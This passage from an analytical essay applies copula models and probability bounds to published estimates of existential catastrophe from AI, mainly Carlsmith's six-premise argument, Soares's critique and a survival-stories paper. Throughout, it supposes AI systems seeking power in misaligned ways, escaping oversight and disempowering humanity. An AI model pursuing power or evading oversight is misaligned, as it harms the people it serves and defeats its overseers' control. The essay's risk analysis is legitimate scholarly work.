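Unlike the Gaussian copula, the Clayton copula ties the scores together much more tightly at one end than at the other. In the credit models, that end is the bottom, where companies fail. Applying the formula directly to c and m makes it the top, so extreme capability and extreme misalignment go together more than mediocre capability and mediocre misalignment do. This is an empirical assumption, and someone could equally assume the reverse.

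ρ and θ are on different scales, so a fair comparison needs a common measure of strength. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, will do. Draw two futures at random. Tau is the probability that the one with the higher capability score also has the higher misalignment score, minus the probability that it has the lower one. For the Gaussian copula tau is (2/π) × arcsin ρ, which is 1/3 at ρ = 0.5. For the Clayton copula Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, give the conversion θ = 2τ / (1 − τ), so a tau of 1/3 means θ = 1. In both models, then, the two rankings agree on two thirds of pairs and disagree on one third.

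### The same rank correlation at three pairs of probabilities

The table gives the joint probability when tau is 1/3. The "reversed Clayton" column uses the same copula, oriented so that dependence is strongest when both variables are low.

| c | m | Independence | Reversed Clayton | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Clayton, θ = 1 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.208 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.292 | 0.40 |
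| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |

For (0.52, 0.40), the pair taken from Carlsmith's figures, the choice of copula family hardly matters. The three dependent models give results within one percentage point of each other, and each differs from the independent model by about eight points. A forecaster with mid-range probabilities who can justify a rank correlation can therefore ignore the debate over which copula to use.

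When both probabilities are 0.10, the Clayton copula gives a joint probability 1.6 times the Gaussian value. When both are 0.01, the Clayton value is almost four times the Gaussian value, 25 times the reversed Clayton value and 50 times the independence value. Two forecasters could therefore agree on c, m and the rank correlation and still report joint probabilities of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, if the first used the reversed Clayton copula and the second used the Clayton.

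The models agree in the middle because a rank correlation summarises the whole distribution of possible futures, and the joint probability is much the same kind of summary when each cut-off splits that distribution roughly in half. At c = m = 0.50, all three dependent models in the table give exactly 1/3. At a tau of 0.5 the match is close but not exact, with the Gaussian copula giving 0.375 and the Clayton copula 0.378.

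The far corner of the cloud hardly affects tau. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs include a future from the top 1% for capability, so almost any rearrangement of the futures in that corner would leave tau about the same. Data from ordinary systems are also weak evidence about that corner. If an auditor scores 100 systems, the expected number in the top 1% on both scales is 0.13 under the Gaussian copula and 0.5 under the Clayton copula, and under either one the most likely count is zero.

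The choice of copula family matters this much only when both events are rare. If c is 0.52 and m is 0.01, the joint probability is 0.0094 under the Gaussian copula and 0.0099 under the Clayton copula, compared with 0.0052 under independence. The joint probability cannot exceed 0.01, and both copulas give values near that limit.

The sign of the dependence can matter more than any of this. A latent correlation of −0.5 might describe a world where developers usually catch misaligned systems and hold them back. At that correlation, the Gaussian copula gives 0.127 for the first pair and 0.0007 for (0.10, 0.10). The second figure is less than a fortieth of its value for the same pair at +0.5.

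### Tail dependence

Tail dependence describes how strongly extreme capability tends to come with equally extreme misalignment. When both marginals equal a small probability p, P(M given C) is K(p, p) / p, and the coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of this ratio as p shrinks towards 0. If the coefficient is above 0, some of the tendency remains however extreme the cut-offs are, but if it is 0, the tendency nearly disappears once they are extreme enough.

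| c = m | P(M given C), Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | P(M given C), Clayton, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.5003 |
| limit | 0 | 0.5 |

As the events get rarer, P(M given C) approaches 2^(−1/θ) under the Clayton copula, which is one half at θ = 1. Under the Gaussian copula it approaches 0 at every correlation below 1, which is what "no tail dependence" means, but it falls slowly. At p = 0.001 the Gaussian P(M given C) is still 54 times what it would be under independence, so c × m can be a poor approximation even without tail dependence.

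The t copula lies between these two. Frey and McNeil build it by scaling two normal scores by the same random amount, which produces joint extremes when that amount is large. It has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and approaches the Gaussian copula as that parameter grows. With four degrees of freedom and a latent correlation of 0.5, its tail dependence is 0.25 while its tau is still 1/3. Frey and McNeil report that at a fixed latent correlation, the t copula tends to produce many more joint defaults than the Gaussian one, even when the degrees of freedom are quite large.

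The differences grow when more than two events must coincide. The previous section considered five systems meant to check one another, each with a 5% chance of being misaligned. Frey and McNeil give the Clayton formula for k events with the same probability p as (k p⁻ᶿ − k + 1)^(−1/θ). At θ = 1, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1/96, or about 1%. A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5 between every pair gives about 0.16%. Both are thousands of times the independence value of about three in ten million. But they differ by a factor of more than six, and a plan that depends on redundant checks might be acceptable at one figure and not at the other.

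None of this is evidence that capability and misalignment have tail dependence. There are almost no observations in which both are extreme. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, lists the Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as options for modelling workflows that contain AI, but this list is not a reason to choose any one of them.

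### Why the correlation of two events often cannot reach 1

The latent correlation is easy to confuse with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the events themselves, which the previous section calculated from scores of 1 and 0. Both are called "correlation", and in a Gaussian model both equal 0 when the events are independent.

A correlation of 1 requires the events to happen in exactly the same futures, which is possible only if they are equally probable. Suppose c = 0.10 and m = 0.50. Even if every future with C also has M, there are still futures with M and without C, making up 40% of the total, and they drag the correlation down. The joint probability is at its maximum of 0.10, so the correlation is

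(0.10 − 0.10 × 0.50) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

For unequal marginals, with p the smaller and q the larger, the maximum correlation is √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))). A correlation of −1 requires exactly one of the events to happen in every future, so the marginals must add up to 1. Geenens notes in the 2019 essay that correlations of 1 and −1 are therefore both possible only when each event has a probability of 0.50.

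An event correlation of 0.33 is therefore hard to interpret. It is the maximum possible for the pair (0.10, 0.50), but a moderate latent correlation of 0.5 produces it for (0.52, 0.40). The same latent correlation produces an event correlation of 0.25 at (0.10, 0.10) and only 0.12 at (0.01, 0.01). Under the Clayton copula with θ = 1, the event correlation instead rises as the events get rarer, from 0.34 at (0.52, 0.40) to 0.47 at (0.10, 0.10) and 0.50 at (0.01, 0.01).

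A forecaster who says that C and M have "a correlation of 0.5" has to specify whether that is a latent correlation or an event correlation. If both probabilities are 0.10, a latent correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.032 in the Gaussian model, while an event correlation of 0.5 gives 0.055. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.50, an event correlation of 0.5 is impossible, though a latent correlation of 0.5 is still possible.

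The marginals and the event correlation together determine the joint probability of two events, but marginals and pairwise correlations are not enough for three or more. If three events each have a probability of 0.50 and every pair is independent, every correlation is 0. The probability that all three happen could then be 0.125, as under full independence, but it could also be 0 or 0.25. Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler, in *Copulas and credit models*, warn lenders that threshold models are "badly specified using default correlation" and can expose their users to considerable risk of error.

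### Why many copulas fit the same table

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only when the variables are continuous. When a variable takes only a few separate values, its distribution function jumps from one height to the next, and the data don't determine the copula between those heights. In the extreme case of two yes/no events, the data determine the copula at only one point inside the unit square.

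Genest and Neslehova measured how much freedom this leaves. For two yes/no variables, they worked out the lowest and highest Kendall's tau among all the copulas that reproduce a given 2×2 table. The gap between the two is never smaller than 1, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. Applied to C and M, their formula is

4 × P(C and M) × P(neither) − 1 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − 4 × P(C and not M) × P(M and not C).

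If two independent events each have probability 0.10, the four cells are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, and tau can be anything from −0.97 to 0.97. The scores behind the events could be almost perfectly positively or negatively related, as long as the copula equals 0.01 at (0.10, 0.10). Evidence that C and M are independent would thus be compatible with very strong dependence at other cut-offs, and we could infer little from a fitted copula parameter about how capability and misalignment are related in general.

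Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Geenens concluded in 2023 that copula methods for non-continuous data "miss entirely their own point", which is to separate the dependence from the marginals. Genest and Neslehova regard copula models for discrete data as valid and useful for simulations and robustness checks, but they warn against carrying over estimation methods from the continuous case. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) reports that several statisticians think the lack of uniqueness has no major practical consequences.

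The choice of copula doesn't matter for filling in a single table, because every copula that fits the table gives the same answers about it. In credit risk, Hamerle and Rösch found in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models* that fitting the wrong copula can bias the parameters and still produce an adequate forecast of losses. But lenders can fit their models to records of defaults, and a parameter estimated from those records can make up for some of the error in the copula's shape. No comparable record exists of dangerously capable systems that turned out misaligned.

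Matching two copulas at one pair of probabilities reduces their disagreement at other pairs but does not remove it. This matters when a forecaster carries the dependence from one pair to another, for instance from mild harms to catastrophes, or from the period ending in 2070 to the one ending in 2030. The Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 and the Clayton copula with θ = 0.435 gave identical tables at (0.10, 0.10), but at (0.01, 0.01) they give joint probabilities of 0.0013 and 0.0024.

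Geenens proposes to drop the copula for yes/no events and use the odds ratio, which is the odds of M given C divided by the odds of M given not C:

P(C and M) × P(neither) / (P(C and not M) × P(M and not C)).

The odds ratio equals 1 under independence, can be any positive number whatever the marginals are, and together with them determines the whole table. Geenens therefore considers it the proper measure of dependence once the effect of the marginals has been removed. Nasri and Rémillard reply that the latent correlation of a Gaussian copula can also take any value whatever the marginals are, and also determines the table once they are known.

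Holding the odds ratio fixed gives different forecasts from holding the latent correlation fixed. At (0.52, 0.40), a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.1. At (0.10, 0.10), keeping that odds ratio gives a joint probability of 0.027, while keeping the latent correlation gives 0.032. At (0.01, 0.01), the figures are 0.0004 and 0.0013. Nasri and Rémillard seem to have the stronger argument, since there is no mathematical reason to assume that the odds ratio, rather than another measure, stays the same as the events become rarer. Extrapolating with either measure means predicting how capability and misalignment are related at levels nobody has observed.

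## How far could dependence move published catastrophe estimates?

Carlsmith's estimate is a convenient test case because he published every factor in it, so anyone can change the dependence between the factors and recalculate. He published an overall probability of about 5% in April 2021, then added a note in May 2022 saying that his probability had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual factors, so the calculations below use the original ones.

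### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate covers only existential catastrophes by 2070 that come from AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

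| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
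| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If the figures are conditional as the table's heading says, multiplying them gives the correct joint probability by the chain rule. A further correction for dependence would then count it twice.

There is good evidence that Carlsmith conditioned each probability after the first on the earlier premises. He explicitly lists the premises that each one supposes. He explains his 65% for premise 4 by saying that supposing premises 2 and 3 raises the probability a lot, because developers would then be tempted to deploy systems that are likely to be misaligned. His two figures for the difficulty of alignment, 40% supposing strong incentives and 35% without that supposition, are further evidence. Using the 35% by mistake in the six-premise product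 would give 4.5% instead of 5.1%. This small correction is the only one for dependence that readers can calculate directly from his published figures.

Someone who shares all of his beliefs would make a worse mistake by multiplying by m, the marginal probability that alignment is hard. His figures determine only part of m. Futures with feasible systems and strong incentives contribute 0.208. Another 13% of futures have feasible systems but weak incentives, and his appendix implies a 15% chance that alignment is hard in those, which adds about 0.02. He gives no figure for the 35% of futures in which nobody can build such systems, so m could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.58. Multiplying m by 0.52 and by the probabilities of the last three premises gives between 2.9% and 7.4%. With the same beliefs, the correct calculation uses the conditional probability instead of m and gives 5.1%.

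### If the 40% was really unconditional

Now suppose the 40% was in effect a marginal probability. A forecaster might write "given premises 1 and 2" next to a number and still think of the same futures as before. Carlsmith warns about this failure of imagination. The joint probability of C and M then depends on how strongly the two are linked, which nobody has estimated.

To see how much this matters, take c = 0.52 for premises 1 and 2 together and m = 0.40 for premise 3, as before. The last three premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.247, which stays fixed as the probability of catastrophe given both C and M. The estimate becomes

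P(catastrophe) = 0.247 × P(C and M).

This is a simplification because the premises only loosely match C and M. Holding 0.247 fixed also assumes that whatever links C to M doesn't affect the later steps. But a race between developers, for example, might make alignment failures both more common and harder to contain.

The table gives the result under ten assumptions about the link. The latent correlations belong to the Gaussian threshold model from the previous section.

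| Assumption about C and M | P(C and M) | P(M given C) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Latent correlation −0.5 | 0.127 | 0.24 | 3.1% |
| Relative risk 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.27 | 3.5% |
| Latent correlation −0.3 | 0.161 | 0.31 | 4.0% |
| Independence | 0.208 | 0.40 | 5.1% |
| Latent correlation 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.49 | 6.3% |
| Relative risk 2 | 0.274 | 0.53 | 6.8% |
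| Latent correlation 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Relative risk 5 | 0.338 | 0.65 | 8.3% |
| Upper Fréchet bound | 0.400 | 0.77 | 9.9% |

At the extremes, dependence at this link can therefore nearly double the estimate or reduce it to zero. A latent correlation of 0.5 in either direction moves it by only about two percentage points, and even a relative risk of 5, which is a very strong claim, leaves it below 9%.

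Carlsmith's uncertainty about the figures themselves is larger. When he used low-end values for every premise, the product was about 0.1%, and when he used high-end values, it was about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread, but he notes that this misses some kinds of correlation. If a pessimistic mood lowers his confidence in several safeguards at once, he will tend to give several premises high values together, and separate draws would seldom produce that combination.

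### How much dependence would it take to cross a threshold?

Few people have an opinion about latent correlations. More of them can say whether misalignment is twice as likely in futures with dangerous capability as in futures without it, so the relative risk r is usually the better quantity to ask about. It gives the joint probability through the formula from the first section,

P(C and M) = c × m × r / (1 − c + c × r).

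Solving this for r shows how much dependence a given conclusion requires. Suppose somebody would change a decision if the probability of catastrophe passed a threshold t. With d for the product of the later premises, the joint probability has to reach J = t / d. The relative risk that produces exactly this value is

r = J × (1 − c) / (c × (m − J)).

The formula works as long as J lies strictly between the Fréchet bounds. If J is above the upper bound, no dependence is strong enough. For c = 0.52, m = 0.40 and d = 0.247:

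| Threshold t | P(C and M) required | P(M given C) required | Relative risk required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.121 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 7.5% | 0.304 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 9% | 0.364 | 0.70 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 0.405 | 0.78 | none is enough |

Lowering the estimate to 1% through this link alone would require misalignment to be about ten times less likely in futures with dangerous capability than in futures without it. This could happen if developers reliably caught and held back misaligned systems, but that would be very hard to do. Raising the estimate to 7.5% would require misalignment to be about three times as likely in futures with dangerous capability, which is easier to imagine.

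The last row shows that dependence between C and M can't alone explain why Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If c, m and the probabilities of the later premises keep their 2021 values, the joint probability of C and M would have to exceed 0.40. But it can't exceed m, which is 0.40, so at least one of the 2021 values must also have risen.

### Higher forecasts of capability

Many forecasters would now put the chance of premise 1, feasibility, well above 65%, because AI has advanced quickly since 2021. If feasibility were certain and the 80% for incentives stayed the same, c would be 0.80. A c of 0.95 would require near certainty about both premises. The table repeats the calculation with m and the later premises unchanged.

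| c | Lower bound | Latent correlation −0.5 | Independence | Relative risk 2 | Latent correlation 0.5 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.80 | 4.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.95 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 9.9% |

As c rises from 0.52 to 0.80 and then to 0.95, the width of the range falls from 9.9 percentage points to 4.9 and then to 1.2. The range narrows only because its lower bound rises, since the upper bound stays at m × 0.247 as long as m is smaller than c. The relative risk needed to reach an estimate of 9% drops from 9.4 at c = 0.52 to 2.6 at c = 0.80. At c = 0.95, the estimate is above 9% even under independence.

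Someone who has become nearly certain that dangerous capability is coming can therefore worry much less about the dependence between capability and misalignment, but estimating m well is still difficult. Keeping m at 0.40 is an assumption. News that capability will arrive sooner could also mean that researchers have less time to work on alignment, in which case m should rise along with c, and the ceiling would rise too.

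### Freeing the other links

The calculation so far treats only one figure as unconditional. If all six were marginal probabilities, the bounds for a chain would put the estimate between 0 and 40%, the smallest of the six. The Clayton copula with θ = 1, which for two events meant a moderate rank correlation of 1/3, gives six events a joint probability of 1 / (the sum of their reciprocal probabilities − 5). For Carlsmith's six figures this is 18.6%, more than three times the original estimate, compared with 7.2% when the same copula links only C and M.

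The number is somewhat doubtful, because several of these premises hardly make sense unconditionally. Premise 6 is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and forecasters can't judge that without supposing that the disempowerment has happened, so they are unlikely to forget the condition. They are much more likely to forget it at premise 3, because the question "is alignment hard?" makes sense on its own.

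The link between premise 4 and premise 5 is more likely to have been underestimated. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doubts that many systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He thinks the range of capability between the two is narrow and that progress might skip it. In a reply published with the critique, Carlsmith says he is sympathetic to this point and had been considering revising premise 5 to reflect more correlation between the two outcomes.

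A large enough revision to premise 5 would change the overall estimate more than any dependence between C and M could. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 60% increases the estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%, which is still below the 9.9% that the strongest dependence between C and M allows, but raising it to 95% increases the estimate to 12.2%. No fixed marginal limits how far premise 5 can be raised, because it was a conditional probability from the start. The Fréchet bounds don't help determine how large the revision should be, which requires a judgment about how quickly AI capabilities will grow and whether governments could react in time.

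### The multiple-stage dispute

Soares also objects to the way the estimate is built. He calls it an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term Carlsmith traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher who expects AI catastrophe. The objection is that anyone who splits a claim into many steps, and tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each, will get a small final probability whatever the subject. If every step is near 50%, a six-step argument gives about 1.6% (1 in 64) and a three-step argument gives 12.5% (1 in 8). Soares points out that 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean.

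Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning a presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. A candidate who survives the first two or three stages has probably done so because of something the forecaster underrated. That same factor will help at the later stages, so the conditional probabilities of passing them should rise steeply. Soares argues that the same holds for AI. If the first couple of steps in someone's argument come true, the reasoning behind them was probably sound, and doubts about the later steps should shrink.

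This argument about dependence is formally right. Multiplying steps is valid only with conditional probabilities, and people do tend to adjust them too little. But it explains the 5% less well. Carlsmith's appendix contains a three-premise version of his argument, and he gives the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If his estimates had simply drifted towards 50% at each step, the product would have been near 12.5%.

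The comparison is a poor test because he had already settled on the six-premise figures and was trying to make all the versions consistent. They are still slightly inconsistent. The three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every future that the six-premise version covers and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least 5.1%, which would require raising the 20% to at least 23%. Both products round to 5%, but the discrepancy suggests that the shorter version restates his existing view and isn't a fresh estimate.

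Carlsmith replies that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning they need several separate things to be true. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is correct to split that into steps and multiply their probabilities. He thinks an argument should be divided into its natural parts, and that if a hidden factor drives several premises at once, it should become a separate premise. In the Trump case, one would ask directly how likely it is that he is a very effective campaigner, while allowing that he could be nominated even if he isn't.

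He is less sure what the hidden factor would be for AI. He suggests fast or concentrated growth in capability, general incompetence across civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he sees little direct connection between how easy alignment is and either when capable AI arrives or how well society responds. He finds a link through the forecaster's beliefs most plausible, because learning that a pessimist was right about one premise would make him trust the same pessimist on the others.

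Soares evidently sees more of a connection. According to a summary of his answers, he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070. He therefore considers misalignment considerably more likely if C happens by 2070 than if it doesn't, which is positive dependence. The disagreement could matter a good deal to a forecaster who started from an unconditional figure for M, but it changes little between the two men, since both give conditional figures.

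The dispute is also about whether to treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. To counter the effects of wording, Carlsmith rewrote his argument as a case for survival and obtained a 95% chance of survival. Soares replies that this version is disjunctive, because humanity survives if *any* premise of the original argument fails. Middling probabilities for the premises therefore raise the estimate of survival, just as they lowered the estimate of catastrophe. He offers instead a conjunctive case for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions (figures he does not endorse), the chance of survival is 22.5%.

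Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, for instance if a mediocre research community proved good enough for an easy problem. Like the original argument, the example has to account for dependence. If its three figures were marginals, dependence alone could put the joint probability anywhere from 0 to 50%. A competent research culture may well be more likely with 20 years to prepare, so the conditional figures should arguably be higher than a first guess.

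### Where 5% and 77% part ways

Soares's figures for the three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, a result he still calls a little low. When he tried the six-premise version he got about 69%, and he takes the difference as a sign that he too fails to raise his later probabilities enough. The difference is evidence that the number of steps affects an estimate, but eight points is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

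Dependence among Carlsmith's premises cannot explain that gap, so the two men must disagree about how likely the individual premises are. Even if all six of his figures are treated as marginal probabilities with the strongest possible positive dependence, the result is only 40%. Keeping his 65% for feasibility and raising every later premise to certainty gives only 65%.

Comparing the three-premise versions shows where.

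| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build, given feasibility | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe, given both | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Timelines contribute the least to the gap. More than half of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the final row, which covers whether society notices smaller disasters and corrects course. Soares predicts it won't, and points to the lack of a worldwide ban on risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling but thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme reaction. The comparison is inexact because Soares says he substituted his own idea of a dangerous system for Carlsmith's definition, which may shift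 some of the disagreement between rows.

The mistake examined above would also barely change his estimate. If his 95% for the second premise were a marginal probability, with c = 0.85 and m = 0.95, the joint probability would have to lie between 0.80 and 0.85, and the estimate between 76% and 81%.

### Routes that the premises leave out

An estimate built from premises can also be too low, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for that reason. For example, developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or accidentally deploy one that didn't look attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient system.

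It is easy to confuse this with underestimated conditional probabilities, since both make the final number too small, but the arithmetic differs:

P(catastrophe) = P(all the premises hold and catastrophe follows) + P(catastrophe with some premise false).

Dependence between the premises changes the first term. The second term consists of omitted routes to catastrophe, which no adjustment to the correlation between C and M will recover. A forecaster can check for error in the first term by supposing that premises 1 and 2 have come true, picturing how that happened, and asking whether 40% is still right for premise 3. They can check the second by supposing that premise 3 has turned out false and asking how likely a catastrophe still is.

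How much the second term matters is debatable. Soares assigns it some extra probability, mostly for accidentally deployed systems and surprising violations of individual premises. Carlsmith doubts that the omitted scenarios account for anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they did account for half, the 5.1% estimate would become 10.3%, slightly more than the strongest possible dependence between C and M could produce. His own allowance of one or two percentage points brings the total to 6% or 7%. The two errors can also occur together. At the upper Fréchet bound, the same allowance would bring the estimate to about 11% or 12%.

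### Survival stories

Newer work also uses the product form. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts with the ways humanity might survive and derives a rough probability of doom from them. Few of the other recent works discussed so far use a product to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Huang and colleagues multiply scores for individual models, which aren't probabilities of catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki use the chain rule but don't give an estimate.

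The paper describes four survival stories. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, humanity may still survive through alignment, because the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or through oversight, because people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. They say the prospects for survival depend on whether the holes in each slice are independent of the holes in the others.

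Dung's published commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes the probability of doom as the product of four probabilities: that the first story fails, that the second fails given that the first has, that the third fails given that the first two have, and that the fourth fails given that the other three have. As with Carlsmith's premises, these conditional probabilities account for any dependence, provided that people estimate them as conditional. If people instead judge each story by itself, the bounds for a chain of four events apply. The probabilities in the next table are invented, and the fourth column again uses the Clayton copula with θ = 1.

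| Chance that each layer fails | Lower bound | Independence | Moderate positive dependence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.3% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 0.16% | 5.9% | 20% |

In the last row of the table, an optimist who is 80% confident in each layer gets a risk of about 1 in 600 if the layers are independent, and a risk 37 times higher under moderate dependence. To keep the risk below 1%, they need 68% confidence in each layer if these are independent, 96% under moderate dependence, and 99% if the layers all fail together. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. That conclusion is much easier to defend if the layers tend to fail together.

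There are reasons to expect the four survival stories to tend to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to them as "structurally independent", which seems to mean that each story faces its own objection. Statistical independence is a stronger claim, and their objections give reason to doubt it. They doubt that a ban will happen because no single player can stop the race to develop AI, and a race would also weaken oversight. They doubt oversight because arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safeguards, so oversight works less well the further AI advances without reaching a technical plateau. Multiplying the stories' failure probabilities leaves out that connection if the estimate for oversight is based on today's systems.

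Dependence could also be negative. If poor oversight made small accidents common, they might frighten governments into a ban, and the second layer would then hold more often in futures where the fourth was weak. Cappelen and colleagues recommend using accidents in this way, but it is hard to judge how often this would work.

Their estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years, while his covers the decades to 2070, and its definition of doom includes futures where people survive without meaningful control over their lives. Alignment must also meet a higher standard over the longer period because, as they stress in their responses to critics, a failure could come at any time.

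Dung's main criticism is that a list of survival stories may leave some out, and every omission makes doom look more likely than it is. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, which hold one another in check because none is strong enough to take over and they don't cooperate. This world is neither a plateau nor a case of alignment, and is at best an unusual form of oversight. He adds that defining "oversight" broadly enough to include it wouldn't help if nobody had that world in mind when choosing the probability.

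He therefore proposes using survival stories to get upper bounds on the probability of doom and arguments like Carlsmith's to get lower bounds. If a lower bound exceeded an upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. This is a sensible check, but his bounds account only for missing scenarios and, unlike the Fréchet bounds, hold only if the conditional probabilities are right. A person who judges the four layers separately and multiplies can get a supposed upper bound of 6% when dependence makes the true figure 20%. Soares's complaint about lukewarm steps also applies here, since doom now needs four failures in a row. The survival-story method can overstate the risk by leaving out a story and understate it by treating the layers as independent, and these errors need not cancel.

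## What happens when forecasters' answers are correlated?

Many published estimates combine several people's answers. Those answers are often correlated, because someone who gives a high probability for one step towards catastrophe may well do the same for the others. The correlation changes the average of their overall estimates, even if every forecaster multiplies the probabilities correctly.

### The covariance formula

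Let X be a forecaster's probability for the first step, and Y the same forecaster's probability for the second step given the first. By the chain rule, XY is that forecaster's joint probability. Write each answer as the average over all forecasters plus a deviation, so that X = E[X] + a and Y = E[Y] + b. Then

XY = E[X] E[Y] + E[X] b + E[Y] a + ab.

The deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average over forecasters. The average of ab is the covariance of X and Y, which leaves

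E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Suppose one forecaster answers (0.9, 0.7) and another answers (0.3, 0.1). The average answers are 0.6 and 0.4, and their product is 0.24. The second row of the table uses the same four numbers but swaps the answers to the second question.

| Answers | Products | Covariance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1) | 0.63 and 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.137 |
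| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.09 and 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.137 |

Anyone who saw only the average answer to each question would report 0.24 in both cases, which is too low by more than a quarter in the first and too high by more than half in the second.

The error comes from averaging the conditional probabilities as if the first step's outcome were no evidence about which forecaster to trust. Someone who trusts the two people in the first row equally gives the first step a probability of 0.6. If it happens, the weight on the person who gave it 0.9 should rise from one half to three quarters. The probability of the second step, given the first, is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55 rather than 0.4, and the correct probability of both steps is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33.

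The formula also applies to one person who is undecided between several views. In the first section's example of a racing world and a calm world, the covariance is 0.0064, which is the difference between the joint probability of 0.0164 and the 0.01 expected under independence.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. It is the same in both rows of the table because swapping answers between forecasters changes the order of multiplication and nothing else. In logarithms, log XY = log X + log Y, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whatever the correlation. The spread is different:

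Var(log XY) = Var(log X) + Var(log Y) + 2 Cov(log X, log Y).

The larger product is 21 times the smaller one in the first row and 2.3 times in the second. Positive correlation between the logarithms of forecasters' answers therefore produces more very low and very high estimates around the same geometric mean.

Forecasters who use geometric means usually average the odds, p / (1 − p), and convert the result back into a probability. This method does depend somewhat on the pairing, giving 19% for the first row and 14% for the second. When all the products are small, the odds are almost equal to the probabilities, so the pairing hardly matters.

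The choice between the means depends on what the numbers represent. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so over many games you would win 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and someone who used it to bet would turn down very good bets.

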